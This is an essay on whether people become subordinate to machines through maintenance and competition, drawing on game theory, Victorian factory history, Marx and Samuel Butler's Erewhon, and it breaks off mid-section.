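# Human dependence on machines: whether maintenance and competition make people subordinate to technological systems

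## What it means to depend on a machine and to be subordinate to it

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were becoming the servants of their machines, because more people every day spent their lives tending and improving them. In his 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon*, he added that nobody could safely stop, since anyone who neglected machinery would fall behind rivals who did not.

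Butler's claim treats dependence and subordination as the same condition. People depend on a machine or system if they would suffer a serious loss without it. They are subordinate if they depend on a system whose requirements override what they want, and they can neither change the system nor leave it. A technological system includes machines and the people, firms, rules and supplies that keep them working. A locomotive, for example, moves only while miners dig coal, a company sells spare parts and signalmen work the line.

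*A Genealogy of Dependency* (Fraser and Gordon, 1994) found that "dependency" in preindustrial English most commonly meant subordination. A dependent was a retainer or servant, and to be dependent was to live by working for someone else, as most people did, without any particular shame. The two meanings separated with industrial capitalism, during the period when Butler was writing. Workingmen who had once rejected wage labour as "wage slavery" began to claim a kind of independence within it, and "dependency" could now refer to a legal, political or economic condition, or to a defect of character.

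The older usage also helps answer a common reply to Butler, that machines depend on people at least as much as people depend on machines. Fraser and Gordon note that preindustrial society widely recognised that masters depended on their men, and a lord who needed his retainers was still their lord. Butler himself insisted that the dependence was mutual, and that machines relied entirely on people to make more of them, so the reply does not refute him.

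### Three cases

A person with a pacemaker, an implanted device that sends electrical pulses to keep the heart in rhythm, may depend on it to stay alive. Someone has to check the device, and its battery runs down, but this upkeep serves a purpose the wearer already has. The wearer therefore depends on the device almost completely but is hardly subordinate to it. If only the manufacturer could service the device and it used that position to dictate terms, the wearer would be subordinate to the manufacturer rather than to the device.

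A town's water supply puts thousands of people in a similar position. Few households could leave it and dig a well. If an elected council controls the supply, the residents can together change its price, source and rules, even though no single household can. If the supply passed to an owner who was accountable to nobody, the residents would depend on it just as much but would lose their control over it.

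A worker may depend far less on the machine that sets their pace than a patient depends on a pacemaker, but during the shift the machine's rate determines when the worker moves and rests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) cites an example from the economist Yanis Varoufakis of warehouse and delivery workers whose "boss" is an algorithm. The software assigns the work and can cut workers' hours or dismiss them if they miss its efficiency standards, and they typically have no way to contest its decisions.

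How subordinate such workers are depends partly on whether they can work elsewhere. The political theorist Frank Lovett, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys, argued in 2010 that someone who can easily find an equally good job depends little on the present one, probably too little to be dominated. This test misses a problem raised by the labour republicans, early critics of industrial capitalism. A worker may be free to leave any particular boss but still be unable to earn a living without some boss. If every warehouse runs the same software, a worker who moves to another one will be managed in much the same way.

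### Can a thing without a will subordinate anyone?

Philosophers disagree about whether people can be subordinate to a machine. Lovett and Philip Pettit, who define freedom as the absence of domination, hold that only agents can dominate. On their view, weather and disease harm people but dominate them only metaphorically. The anthropologist Antweiler (2022), in *On Dependence, Dependency, and a Dependency Turn*, excludes non-human things from social dependence as well. He limits it to relations among people and their institutions because, in his view, non-human things behave but do not act. By that definition, nobody is socially dependent on a steam engine, though many people may be socially dependent on its owner.

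The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this view with William Clare Roberts's reading of Marx, in which market forces themselves dominate people. Producers must make what is most profitable, even when they think something else would be better, or lose the market to competitors who make it. No person has ordered them to do so. Defenders of the agent view answer that people dominate one another *through* markets and institutions, which are sources of power but do not hold power themselves.

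Much of this disagreement becomes less important if we count people as part of the system. An engine has no will, but the mill that uses it has an owner, who faces competitors. People still disagree about whether a remedy should start with the person who holds the power or with the arrangement that would give a successor the same power.

The opposite danger is applying the term "subordination" too broadly. Theorists speak of "cheap domination" when an account makes domination an unavoidable part of social life, so that nobody could sensibly complain of it. Subordination to machines would have the same problem if people counted as subordinate to every machine they would miss.

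### Four questions

The pacemaker and the warehouse differ on four questions, which apply equally to a power grid or a stock exchange: what people would lose without the system, whose requirements set the pace and the terms, whether people can refuse or change the system individually or collectively, and who benefits from it.

Withdrawal cost is what people would lose if a system stopped, including the time they would need to replace it. *Interdependence and Power* (Baldwin, 1980) applied a similar idea to relations between states, treating dependence as the opportunity cost of breaking a relationship, or the value of what the parties would forgo. It drew on the economist Albert Hirschman, who held that a country's gain from trade was also the part of its well-being that its trading partners could take away. On this view, the benefit people get from a machine is also what they would lose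 without it, so a machine that nobody depended on would be of little use.

The measure compares life now with life after the loss, and leaves out life before adoption. A town that filled in its wells when the mains arrived will be worse off when a main bursts than a town that never had mains. People can therefore suffer greatly from losing a technology and still regret having adopted it. In Baldwin's extreme example, even states at war count as interdependent if each would rather keep fighting than accept the consequences of ending the war. Baldwin also observes that a country can depend on trade without depending on any particular partner. In the same way, a household can depend on electricity without depending on one supplier.

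Some requirements about pace and terms are physical. A boiler fails if it runs dry, whatever the hour. Others are human decisions built into equipment, such as the speed of a conveyor belt, which a manager could turn down. Subordination is at issue when either kind of requirement conflicts with what people want and the people give way. But people's wants are uncertain evidence, because they adapt. Butler ended his letter by saying that people were "absolutely acquiescent in our bondage", and several theorists in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey likewise hold that domination is most complete where its victims accept the values that justify it. Taken too far, this view lets an observer declare anyone subordinate against their own testimony. People's choices when they have a real alternative are better evidence than their contentment or a theorist's suspicion of it.

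The question about refusal applies to individuals and to groups, and the water supply shows that the answers can differ. Collective refusal is an agreement or rule by which rivals give up or limit a technology together. Everyone acting together could refuse almost anything, so it matters whether they can coordinate. Lovett distinguishes a merely possible team from a latent one, which has already solved the problem of coordination or is about to. The students in an ordinary classroom are a merely possible team. They could drive out their professor if they all rose at once, but no student has reason to expect the others to join in, so the professor can ignore the possibility. A population that could switch off a system only by an agreement it has no means of reaching is in the same position as the students.

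Gains to owners, attendants or customers do not by themselves settle whether people are subordinate to machines. Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people on the whole treat horses and dogs, and thought people would probably be better off for it. Pettit would say that this kindness makes no difference, because anyone with unchecked power to interfere with others dominates them even without using it. Eva Kittay, writing about people who rely on carers, holds that unequal power over a dependent person becomes domination only when it is abused. Someone who agrees with Kittay can accept much well-managed dependence that Pettit would want to put under outside control.

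### Maintenance and competition

Butler's argument needs a process that leads people from using machines to serving them, and he offered two. One is maintenance, the work of feeding, repairing, supervising and improving machines. Once people rely on what a machine produces, a stoppage hurts them, so they assign someone to prevent stoppages. That person's skill and wages then depend on the machine too, which is another reason to keep it running. The machine doesn't have to want anything for this to happen, just as a leaking roof can get a householder out of bed at night without wanting to.

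The other process is competition. Competitive pressure is the loss that a person, firm or state suffers by declining a technology its rivals use, and it comes from those rivals. Machines need no cunning to spread this way, though Butler implied it when he wrote in *Erewhon* that they "have got man to do their struggling for them". If one mill installs a faster loom and sells cheaper cloth, customers move to it, and the owner of a competing mill must buy the loom or lose the business. The only wishes involved are those of buyers who want cheap cloth and owners who want to stay solvent.

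Butler took his model of an unintended process from biology. In *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), the editor describes Butler's dialogue on the *Origin of Species* as the earliest result of his study of Charles Darwin. In natural selection, living things vary, their offspring inherit many of the variations, and more are born than can survive. Those whose variations suit their surroundings leave more offspring, so the population changes over many generations without anyone choosing the direction. In selective breeding, a person allows only chosen animals to reproduce, such as the woolliest sheep or the fastest horses. The breeder intends each pairing but may not foresee the breed that results a hundred generations later.

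Machines fall under the second description. In Butler's account, "human selection" shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals, because people keep and copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. Competition also selects people for their skill at breeding machines, since those who back the better machines prosper and the others fail. Butler acknowledged that the analogy with animals is incomplete, because steam engines have no young and a design passes to the next generation only if somebody builds it again. People could in principle decline to build it, but whether they can do so in practice depends on what their rivals do.

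### A game between two rivals

Two firms must each decide whether to adopt a new machine. If neither adopts it, each gets a payoff of 3. If both adopt it, each gets 2, because both have paid for the machine and neither has gained an advantage. If only one adopts it, that firm gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each cell in the table lists firm A's payoff first and firm B's second.

| | B refrains | B adopts |
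|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A adopts | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B refrains from adopting the machine, firm A gets 4 by adopting it and 3 by refraining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by refraining. A gains one unit by adopting whatever B does, so it adopts. B reasons the same way, and both end up with 2, though each would have had 3 if both had refrained. Neither can improve its result alone, because a firm that gave up its machine would drop from 2 to 1.

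This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, working at the Rand Corporation, tested such a game in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not make the mutually damaging choice every time. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that this showed little about a single round, since players who meet again can punish and reward each other. Rivals who face each other year after year therefore have more room for restraint than the table suggests.

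They have even more if they can bind themselves. Suppose both firms agree to a fine of 2 units for adopting. If the rival refrains, a firm now gets 2 by adopting and 3 by refraining. If the rival adopts, the firm gets 0 by adopting and 1 by refraining. Refraining is therefore better whatever the rival does. With these payoffs, any fine above 1 unit is enough if somebody can enforce it.

Allowing firms to opt out of the contest helps less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player may opt out, and both then receive a payoff between those for mutual adoption and mutual restraint, say 2.5. Mutual adoption is no longer stable, because either firm does better by leaving. But a firm whose rival refrains still gains most by adopting, so the option to leave limits the firms' losses but does not restore the payoff of 3 for mutual restraint.

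The outcome would be different if the machine saved so much labour that two adopters got 5 each, with the other entries in the original table unchanged. A would still prefer adopting, by 4 to 3 if B refrains and by 5 to 1 if B adopts. The same is true for B, so both firms would adopt as before, but they would now reach the best outcome in the table. The competitive pressure would also be stronger, because a firm that held out against an adopting rival would lose 4 units, compared with 1 in the first game. The strength of competitive pressure therefore does not show whether its results are bad, and a firm that had to adopt may have got the outcome it wanted.

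Even the first version does not prove subordination. Two firms stuck with a payoff of 2 are worse off than they need to be, but whether they are subordinate depends on whether they could agree on a rule like the fine. The table also covers only the two owners. It leaves out the buyers, who may be getting cheaper cloth, and the loom workers, who may be working faster to keep up.

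## Factory workers as attendants of machines: from Carlyle and Ure to Marx, 1829 to 1867

The game between two mill owners leaves out the people who work the looms. A weaver with a hand loom at home threw the shuttle and pressed the treadles at whatever speed they chose, and could stop to eat or talk. In a steam-powered mill, one engine drove all the looms through a shaft and belts and set their speed, while the weaver watched the machine and corrected its faults.

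Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), traced this change to machines taking over the worker's tools rather than to the engines that drove them. People who could spin two threads at once were "almost as scarce as two-headed men", but the spinning jenny had 12 to 18 spindles from the start. Once a mechanism held the tools, the worker's muscles were only one possible source of power, and steam was a better one. A steam engine made its own power from coal and water, worked in every season and could stand in a town, whereas a waterwheel had to stay by its river. Where one machine fed the next, their numbers and speeds also had to match. Engineers divided the mill's work to suit the machines and the workers adapted, whereas masters in hand workshops had fitted each step to the people who did it.

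Charles Turner Thackrah wrote "While the engine works, the people must work" in an 1832 book on occupational disease, in a passage about mills full of flax dust. Writers on this subject usually quote the line as "Whilst the engine runs the people must work" and commonly, but mistakenly, credit it to James Kay, who described the cotton workers of Manchester the same year. B. L. Hutchins and A. Harrison credited Kay in their 1903 history of factory legislation, and later authors copied them. Kay called the workers "drudges who watch the movements, and assist the operations, of a mighty material force". Edward Baines printed the two passages one after the other in 1835, which may explain the confusion.

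The engine's speed also rose. In 1844 the reformer Lord Ashley told the House of Commons that a worker following a pair of spinning mules, machines with a carriage that rolled back and forth, walked 8 miles in a twelve-hour day in 1815 and 20 miles in 1832. He added that power looms made 60 picks, or passes of the weft thread, a minute in 1819 and 140 in 1842. Ashley was campaigning for shorter hours, and Marx, who reprinted his figures, queried one of the dates, but these reasons for doubt would not easily account for loom speeds more than doubling.

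### The machinery question

Contemporaries called the dispute over machinery's effects on workers "the machinery question". Its most urgent part concerned employment. Workers had resisted machines long before steam, sometimes with the law on their side. Marx recounts the case of the ribbon loom, which let an inexperienced boy weave several ribbons at once. Leiden prohibited it after riots, Cologne banned it in 1676, and an imperial edict of 1685 forbade it throughout Germany. The bans did not last. The Dutch authorities permitted the loom under conditions in 1661, and Saxony openly allowed it in 1765. By the 1810s, when the Luddites broke machines in the English manufacturing districts, the government was defending the use of machinery.

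Political economists such as James Mill and J. R. McCulloch argued that machinery which displaced workers also freed enough capital to employ them again. Marx tested this claim on an imaginary carpet factory. The owner pays 100 men £30 a year each, dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he has saved on machinery. He cannot use that money to hire anyone else, because it is now in the machines. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid about 16 of the 50. David Ricardo, an economist of the previous generation, had conceded that machinery could create a "redundant population", and Marx praised him for it. Marx also accepted that mills created work in mines, docks and machine shops, but he complained that the new jobs seldom went to the people who had lost the old ones.

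Hand-loom weavers came to depend on machinery without tending it. Machine spinning made yarn so cheap and plentiful that they had full work and rising earnings, which drew more people into the trade until it had 800,000 weavers by Marx's count. Then the power loom undercut the price of their cloth. Weavers could still refuse to work in a mill, but they could not avoid competing with its prices. Many who kept weaving by hand lived with their families on 2½d a day, and some starved.

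In *Signs of the Times* (1829), the essayist Thomas Carlyle called his own time the "Age of Machinery", in which the weaver's shuttle "falls into iron fingers that ply it faster". He thought the change went deeper than employment. He granted that a given amount of labour could now feed, clothe and house people much better, and he observed that wealth was becoming more concentrated and widening the distance between rich and poor, but he left those matters to the economists. He worried most about the machinery of committees, societies, academies and party organisations. He complained that anyone with a truth to speak now had to call a public meeting, appoint a committee and eat a public dinner first.

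Carlyle concluded that "Men are grown mechanical in head and in heart, as well as in hand." He relied on a satirist's collection of examples, which doesn't establish how widely this habit of mind had spread, but he gave an early description of people's wants adapting to the systems around them.

Andrew Ure, a chemist who toured the factory districts of Lancashire, Cheshire and Derbyshire, published the best-known defence of the mills in 1835. He held that the most perfect manufacture would need no manual labour. Critics charged that the steam engine drove weavers at its own speed. Ure replied that it left them almost nothing to do, and that hand weavers worked far harder, in damp hovels, for lower pay. He also thought that working under a machine could be less harsh than working under a man. Woollen mills still used a hand process called slubbing, which turned rolls of carded wool into a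 loose cord for the spinners, and a slubber who drank could terrorise the children who joined the rolls for him. Ure argued that self-acting machinery would end the slubber's power over them.

Ure was equally frank about other powers that machinery took from workers. Mill owners had wanted a self-acting mule, one that moved its own carriage, because skilled spinners went on strike. Ure concluded that "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility", a line that Marx quoted against him. Workers with no experience of drunken slubbers might reasonably have thought the invention less charitable than Ure did.

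Nine years later Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, sent the hero of his novel *Coningsby* to the mills of Manchester. In a passage quoted by the Victorian Web, the narrator says that "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines", a sight that prompted "curious, and even awful, speculation". Samuel Butler would later ask whether this amounted to reproduction. In 1844 it mattered more immediately to skilled engineers, because until then their handwork had limited how many machines anyone could build. After the engineers' strikes of 1851, James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, introduced self-acting machine tools, cut his adult workforce from 1,500 men to 750, and reported a considerable increase in profits. People still had to design and supervise the tools, but each employer needed fewer workers.

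### From linkage to watchman

Marx accepted much of Ure's description of the factory but rejected his approval of it. He first worked out his account in notebooks of 1857 and 1858, in a passage later editors called the "Fragment on Machines". It describes an automatic system of machinery driven by "a moving power that moves itself". In the text that MR Online (2019) reproduces, the workers are "cast merely as its conscious linkages". They connect the system's moving parts, and they have to be conscious to notice when a thread breaks.

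In a craftsman's shop, the craftsman's knowledge of what comes next unifies the work. Marx argued that in the mill the machinery unified it, and each worker did a small task at one point in the machinery. Because the machinery was itself the product of earlier labour, the worker faced past labour that somebody else owned. Marx called this past labour "the power which rules" living labour. He immediately added that this power was the form of capital, so he was not attributing aims to the machines themselves.

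Later in the same notebooks, published as the *Grundrisse* (1993 edition), Marx describes a better position for the attendant. As machines do more, the worker "steps to the side" of production and becomes its "watchman and regulator", setting a natural process going in industrial form and using it to master nature. Two people watching identical machines could therefore be in opposite positions, with one directing the process for their own purposes and the other waiting for a thread to snap because the process requires it.

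Scholars disagree about how far to rely on the more hopeful passage. *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* connects its vocabulary with the "March of Intellect", the British enthusiasm for mass education in the 1820s, and reads Marx as expecting shared social knowledge to weaken capital's hold. Heinrich (2013), in *The 'Fragment on Machines'*, regards the passage as a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*. When Marx wrote it, he had not yet developed the idea of relative surplus value, the extra profit an employer gains when workers need less of the day to produce the equivalent of their own wages. That idea explains how labour-saving machinery can strengthen the employer, and why watching over a machine does not in itself give a worker control.

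Chapter 15 of *Capital* describes the watchman's job as it was in the mills. A worker sets a hand tool in motion, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him" and he follows its movement. His skill also passes into the machine. In 1854 a committee of master spinners reminded their workers that a common labourer could learn the job with six months' training. Marx concluded that employers could replace the people at the machines at any time without stopping the work.

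The mill therefore needed attendants but hardly depended on any particular one. An attendant with no other trade needed this mill or another like it. Marx called this "helpless dependence upon the factory as a whole, and therefore upon the capitalist". The few engineers, mechanics and joiners who repaired the machinery escaped this dependence, and their standing rose while that of the workers who fed the machines fell. Marx called these repairers a superior class of workmen, some of them scientifically educated.

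### Why owners ran machines day and night

Marx asked why labour-saving machines had so often lengthened the working day. Part of his answer was what he called "moral depreciation". Besides rusting and wearing out, a machine loses value when somebody builds the same machine more cheaply or brings out a better one, even if it still works perfectly.

His most dramatic case came from the mathematician Charles Babbage. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), Babbage reported that a frame for making patent net, a kind of machine lace, had cost £1,200 and sold a few years later for £60 in good repair. At the height of the speculation, makers abandoned half-built machines because newer designs had already made them useless.

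An owner can reduce this risk by wearing the machine out sooner. In Marx's example, a machine that runs 16 hours a day for 7½ years does as much work as one that runs 8 hours a day for 15 years, which is 36,000 hours at 300 working days a year. Running it 16 hours a day lets the owner recover its price and earn the same total profit in half the time, and halves the period in which a better design might appear.

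Babbage's prices show how much this could matter. Suppose a net frame costs £1,200, would last 36,000 hours, and earns back 8d of that cost for each hour it runs. After five years a better frame appears, and the old one then sells for only £60.

| Hours run each day | Hours run in five years | Cost recovered | Loss after selling for £60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12,000 | £400 | £740 |
| 16 | 24,000 | £800 | £340 |
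| 24 | 36,000 | £1,200 | none |

An owner who stopped the frame at night has lost more than half its price, a loss that running it continuously would have prevented. According to Marx, the makers of this kind of net extended their working day from 8 hours to 24. The incentive to keep a machine running is strongest when it is new to an industry, because improvements then come fastest and early adopters have higher profits to collect before their rivals catch up.

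Rent, rates and insurance also had to be paid whether the mill ran or not. A cotton manufacturer named Ashworth told the economist Nassau Senior that a labourer who lays down his spade makes eighteen pence of capital useless, while a worker who leaves the mill makes £100,000 useless. Marx ridiculed this claim, but Ashworth's figures also explain why owners feared strikes, since workers who were easy to replace individually could together leave all that capital idle.

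The argument about obsolescence explains why owners ran machines for long hours, but it doesn't by itself explain why each worker's day was long. The net makers ran their frames around the clock with "double sets of hands", and some net machines ran eighteen hours a day with three men working six hours each. An owner can recover the cost of a machine just as quickly with two shifts as with one exhausted crew. Marx gave two other causes for individual workers' long days. Machinery had made many people redundant, so those in work could not easily refuse long hours, and mills employed many women and children, whom owners found more docile.

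Marx gave another reason why owners lengthen the working day, based on his theory of value. He argued that if profit comes only from unpaid hours of labour, two workers on a machine cannot supply as many of those hours as the 24 workers they replace, so the owner extends the day to make up the difference. His argument about obsolescence does not depend on this theory. It assumes only that machines fall in price and that owners worry about this.

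If every owner doubles the running time, the extra net may lower the price, and each hour of running then recovers less of the machine's cost. But an owner who alone returns to short hours still recovers that cost more slowly than the others. The pressure to run a net frame at midnight comes from competitors and the prospect of a better frame, which may not yet exist, rather than from the machine itself.

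### Is the master the machine or its owner?

Marx blamed the capitalist use of machinery rather than concluding from this that machines rule people. Machinery considered alone, he wrote, shortens hours, lightens labour and increases the wealth of producers, but in the service of capital it does the opposite. The passage is sarcastic because the economists he was attacking drew the same distinction to argue that, since the harm did not come from machinery as such, there was no real harm, and anyone who complained must want to abolish machines. Marx compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, blaming the knife for the cut throat and warning the jury what would become of surgery without knives. He thought workers had needed time and experience to learn to attack the way owners used machines instead of the machines themselves.

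A strike in Wiltshire in 1863 supports him. The cloth manufacturer Harrup fined his roughly 30 power-loom weavers sixpence for being two minutes late and eighteen pence for ten minutes, when they earned at most ten to twelve shillings a week. A boy blew a whistle to start work, often before six o'clock, and the premises had no clock. The strikers offered to come back if Harrup replaced the boy with a clock and adopted a fairer scale of fines. He took 19 women and girls to court for breach of contract, and the magistrates fined them all. The weavers already followed a machine all day, but they asked for a clock as well because it would at least have been the same for everyone.

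The machine is harder to separate from its owner where its design serves the owner. In another passage of the notebooks, collected in For Work / Against Work's *Marx on Machines*, Marx called the development of tools into machinery "not an accidental moment of capital", because it reshaped the tools into a form suited to capital. The self-acting mule fits this description. Marx also conceded in *Capital* that any large group working together with machinery needs some common regulation. He thought the factory code was a caricature of that regulation. Workers who took over a mill could abolish the fines, but they would still have to arrive at the same time and keep up with the spindles, at least until they agreed to slow them down.

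Whether the owner is really the master also depends on whether the owner could have acted differently. Leonard Horner, a factory inspector, reasoned in 1845 that any sensible mill owner already ran the machinery as fast as was safe for the machines, the cloth and the workers. He concluded that nobody could produce as much in eleven hours as in twelve. Almost all the mill owners agreed with him.

Robert Gardner had already cut the working day at his two large mills in Preston from twelve hours to eleven, on 20 April 1844. After about a year he reported the same output at the same cost. He had also run the machines 2% faster in the spinning and carding rooms, so the clearest result comes from the weaving room, where only the hours had changed. The weavers' average pay rose from 10s. 1½d. a week to 10s. 3½d. Because they earned a fixed rate per piece, their total output must have risen slightly,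 and their output per hour by roughly 11%. Workers told the inspector that they had "the reward ever before us of getting away sooner at night".

The weaving figures cover only about ten weeks after the change, and Gardner, the owner, had volunteered for the experiment. They still show that he could shorten the day by at least an hour at no cost, and that the twelve-hour day was partly a habit that owners had mistaken for a necessity. Horner later used his own prediction as an example of how badly he had underestimated both machines and people.

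Gardner's result doesn't show what an owner could do when a shorter day did reduce output. John Fielden, a manufacturer who wanted shorter hours, wrote in 1836 that masters with a supply of destitute children had first established the long day and could then "impose it on their neighbours with the greater facility". Marx thought Fielden had mistaken the earliest form of long hours for their cause, but Fielden described their spread as a competitor would. An observer of the net trade likewise warned that more powerful machines tended to reduce small owners to journeymen, who worked for wages on other people's machines.

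The owner had some freedom, though less than Marx's caricatures suggest and more than the owners claimed. Harrup could have bought a clock whatever his rivals did, but he could not have halved his hours on his own if that had raised the price of his cloth. Even so, his position differed from his weavers', since an owner under pressure could usually sell the mill and live on the proceeds, and he kept the profits until then. A kinder owner would have dealt with the whistle and perhaps taken an hour off the working day, but the other changes required something that bound every mill at once.

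### The Factory Acts

Parliament supplied part of that through the Factory Acts. An Act of August 1833 restricted the work of children and young people in textile mills, another followed in 1844, and the Ten Hours Act of 1847 set a ten-hour limit for women and young people. The limits also affected men, because mills relied on women and the young to keep the machinery going. For an owner who wanted shorter hours but feared being undersold, the law worked like the fine in the two-firm game, because his rivals now had to shorten their hours too.

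Owners continued to resist the Factory Acts. Between 1848 and 1850, many ran their mills with relays, moving people on and off the machines in turns. The Acts also required working children to attend school, so some Scottish manufacturers avoided employing children covered by this rule, and woollen mills brought in new devices to do their work.

The predicted ruin did not happen. The number of mills in Lancashire grew by 4% between 1839 and 1850, by 19% between 1850 and 1856, and by 33% between 1856 and 1862. A booming export trade may explain much of this growth, so the figures do not show that shorter hours caused it, but they do show that the industry could survive a limit on hours that its owners had called impossible.

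The Acts limited working hours, and owners began to compete over speed. They ran the machines faster and gave each worker more of them to tend. Mule spindles that had turned 5,000 times a minute in 1839 turned 6,000 times by 1862. Ferrand, a member of Parliament, reported in 1863 that one person working alone now minded three looms, and sometimes four, whereas one person with two helpers had once minded two. He said that twelve hours' work had been squeezed into fewer than ten. One inspector thought that the "exhausting state of excitement" needed to keep up with the machinery probably contributed to deaths from lung disease.

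The workers had still gained two hours a day away from the engine, which no single mill could take back. Marx expected the faster pace to make another reduction unavoidable, and by 1867 factory workers in Lancashire had begun campaigning for an eight-hour day.

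## Samuel Butler's argument, 1863 to 1872

Through the Factory Acts, Parliament set terms for the use of machinery. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, argued that people in general were losing the power to set such terms.

Butler was 27 and had come to the subject through biology rather than industry. Jones (1913), in *Samuel Butler*, records that Butler's father was a rector and his grandfather a famous headmaster who became a bishop. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, Butler left Cambridge, decided against a career in the Church and sailed for New Zealand in October 1859 to make money farming sheep. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. His sheep run was about 90 miles from Christchurch, but he spent much of his time in the town and wrote for its newspaper, *The Press*.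 He signed "Darwin Among the Machines" as "Cellarius", which Primrose (1960), in *Butler and Mesopotamia*, explains as a Latin form of his surname.

In the letter, Butler took the lever as the ancestor of all machines and compared it with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship. He proposed that machines were now forming a new kingdom, as plants had after minerals and animals had after plants. Engineers were giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power" every day, which he thought would do for them what intellect had done for people. He therefore expected machines to succeed people as the dominant beings on earth.

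Butler returned to England in 1864, rewrote the letter for a London paper in 1865, and rewrote it again for his novel *Erewhon or, Over the Range* (1872). The novel is set in a country hidden behind mountains, whose people live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. When the narrator arrives, a magistrate finds his watch, looks at it with hatred and takes him to a museum full of broken steam engines. A scholar later gives him the treatise that had persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy their machinery about five hundred years earlier. Chapters 23 to 25, the "Book of the Machines", are the narrator's abridged translation of it.

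The argument therefore belongs to a fictional author, whose translator skips the parts he cannot follow and says in a footnote that he does not believe the theory. Some reviewers concluded that the chapters were a joke at Darwin's expense. In a letter to Darwin, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler said he was "sincerely sorry" that critics had thought so. In the preface to the second edition, he called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hinted that he had a different book in mind, which the letter's editors identify as Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736).

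By Butler's own account, the comparisons between engines and animals are partly parody. The claims about coal, rivals and population don't rest on those comparisons, so readers can judge them like any other claims about how people live. *Babbage Meets Darwin* assumes that the passages it quotes from the novel express Butler's own views. But one of them, a fear that the human body will degenerate, comes from a character who opposes the treatise and defends machines. Butler wrote both sides, so it is safer to credit the case against machines to the treatise's Erewhonian author.

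### Six premises

Without its digressions, the case has six premises:

1. People cannot live without machines. If they lost every machine and all knowledge of how to make one, they would become extinct "in six weeks" (chapter 24).
2. Machines work only while people serve them, as stokers, colliers and the crews of coal ships do (chapter 24).
3. Machines cannot struggle against one another, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects machinery ends up "left behind in the race of competition" (chapter 24).
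4. People are part of the machines' reproductive system, as the humble bee, or bumblebee, is part of the red clover's (chapter 24).
5. Machines improve far faster than human bodies (chapters 23 and 24).
6. The change is too gradual to provoke resistance (chapters 24 and 25).

The author concludes that machines will become as far above people as people now are above animals. To prevent this, the author argues, people must halt mechanical progress and destroy the more advanced machines while they still can.

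The six-week estimate covers much more than engines. Butler has the author imagine removing every knife, lever and rag of clothing, along with all machine-made food. The author includes all of these because he defines a machine as any device, even a hen's eggshell. By that definition people have depended on machines since the Stone Age, and the estimate does not show that steam has changed their position.

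In a later, more precise passage, Butler argues that suddenly losing steam power would leave people worse off than before they had it, because their numbers have grown. It would be as if the population had doubled with no additional means of feeding it. Suppose a country can feed 10 million people without steam and 20 million with it, on the same ration each. Once the population reaches 20 million, people eat no better than their ancestors did. If the engines then stop, the average ration falls by half. People can therefore come to depend heavily on a technology that has never made the average person better fed.

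Steam power also changed the upkeep that machines needed. A spade needs no fuel, because the digger's food powers it. A steam engine has its own furnace, or "stomach", which other people must fill. Butler calls the stoker "almost as much a cook for his engine as our own cooks for ourselves". Colliers, coal merchants and the crews of coal trains and ships work to supply the stoker. Butler asks whether more people now tend machines than tend other people, but he gives no figures.

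The coal trade did employ a great many people, but a collier who supplies fuel for a railway engine also indirectly serves the train's passengers. The number of attendants doesn't settle whose purposes they serve. That number is also not certain to keep rising. In chapter 25 the author marvels at engines that oil themselves and at the governor, a device that regulates an engine's power, and by then James Nasmyth had already halved his workforce with self-acting tools. The total could still grow if engines multiplied faster than the number of attendants per engine fell, but the author does not show that they did.

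Butler does not make the point about competition in his 1863 letter. There, people breed machines because they find them useful, and "our infatuated race" might presumably recover from its infatuation. In *Erewhon*, anyone who recovered would still have to compete with everyone who had not. Butler writes that people are punished for neglecting machines, using inferior ones, failing to invent better ones, and destroying them without replacing them. These are exactly the things the author wants people to do. People can destroy a whole class of machines without penalty if they replace it with a better one, so they can discard any particular machine and still rely on machinery as much as before. He names nobody whom competition ruined, although the hand-loom weavers would have been a good example.

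The author answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. He points out that red clover sets seed only with the help of the humble bee, yet nobody concludes that it has no reproductive system. He adds that engines do not need to produce other engines themselves. Each part of an engine comes from machines that make only that part, so he considers a complicated machine more like a city than a single animal.

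A bee pollinates clover while looking for food, just as an engineer may build lathes only for the wages. The comparison explains how people can help machines multiply without intending to. It does not show that people are servants of machines, because the bee and the clover both benefit and neither commands the other. Unlike a bee with clover, an engineer can also redesign the lathe or campaign to ban it.

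Butler has the author assume that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, then point to how far machines have come in the last thousand. If the twenty million years were a single day, the thousand would take up about its last four seconds. The author considers existing machines harmless and fears only how fast they are changing. He is extrapolating, and a thousand years of improvement do not guarantee another thousand. But the pace gives him a reason for urgency, because he expects no comparable advance in human bodies or minds.

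He expects little resistance because change that is fast in geological terms can still be slow compared with a human life. "The servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master," he writes in chapter 24. People he disagrees with state the idea most fully in chapter 25. They say that the change will be so gradual, and custom so powerful, that human and machine desires will never clash. They find this reassuring, but he regards their calm as the danger. Yet the Luddites had broken machines half a century before Butler wrote. Gradual change may explain why people who gain a little each year do not object, but people whom a machine ruins within a few years often have.

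### The engine driver

The author next considers whether it matters that an engine has no will. A locomotive with its steam up cannot help moving along the rails, but its driver can stop it whenever he pleases. The driver therefore seems to have a freedom that the engine lacks.

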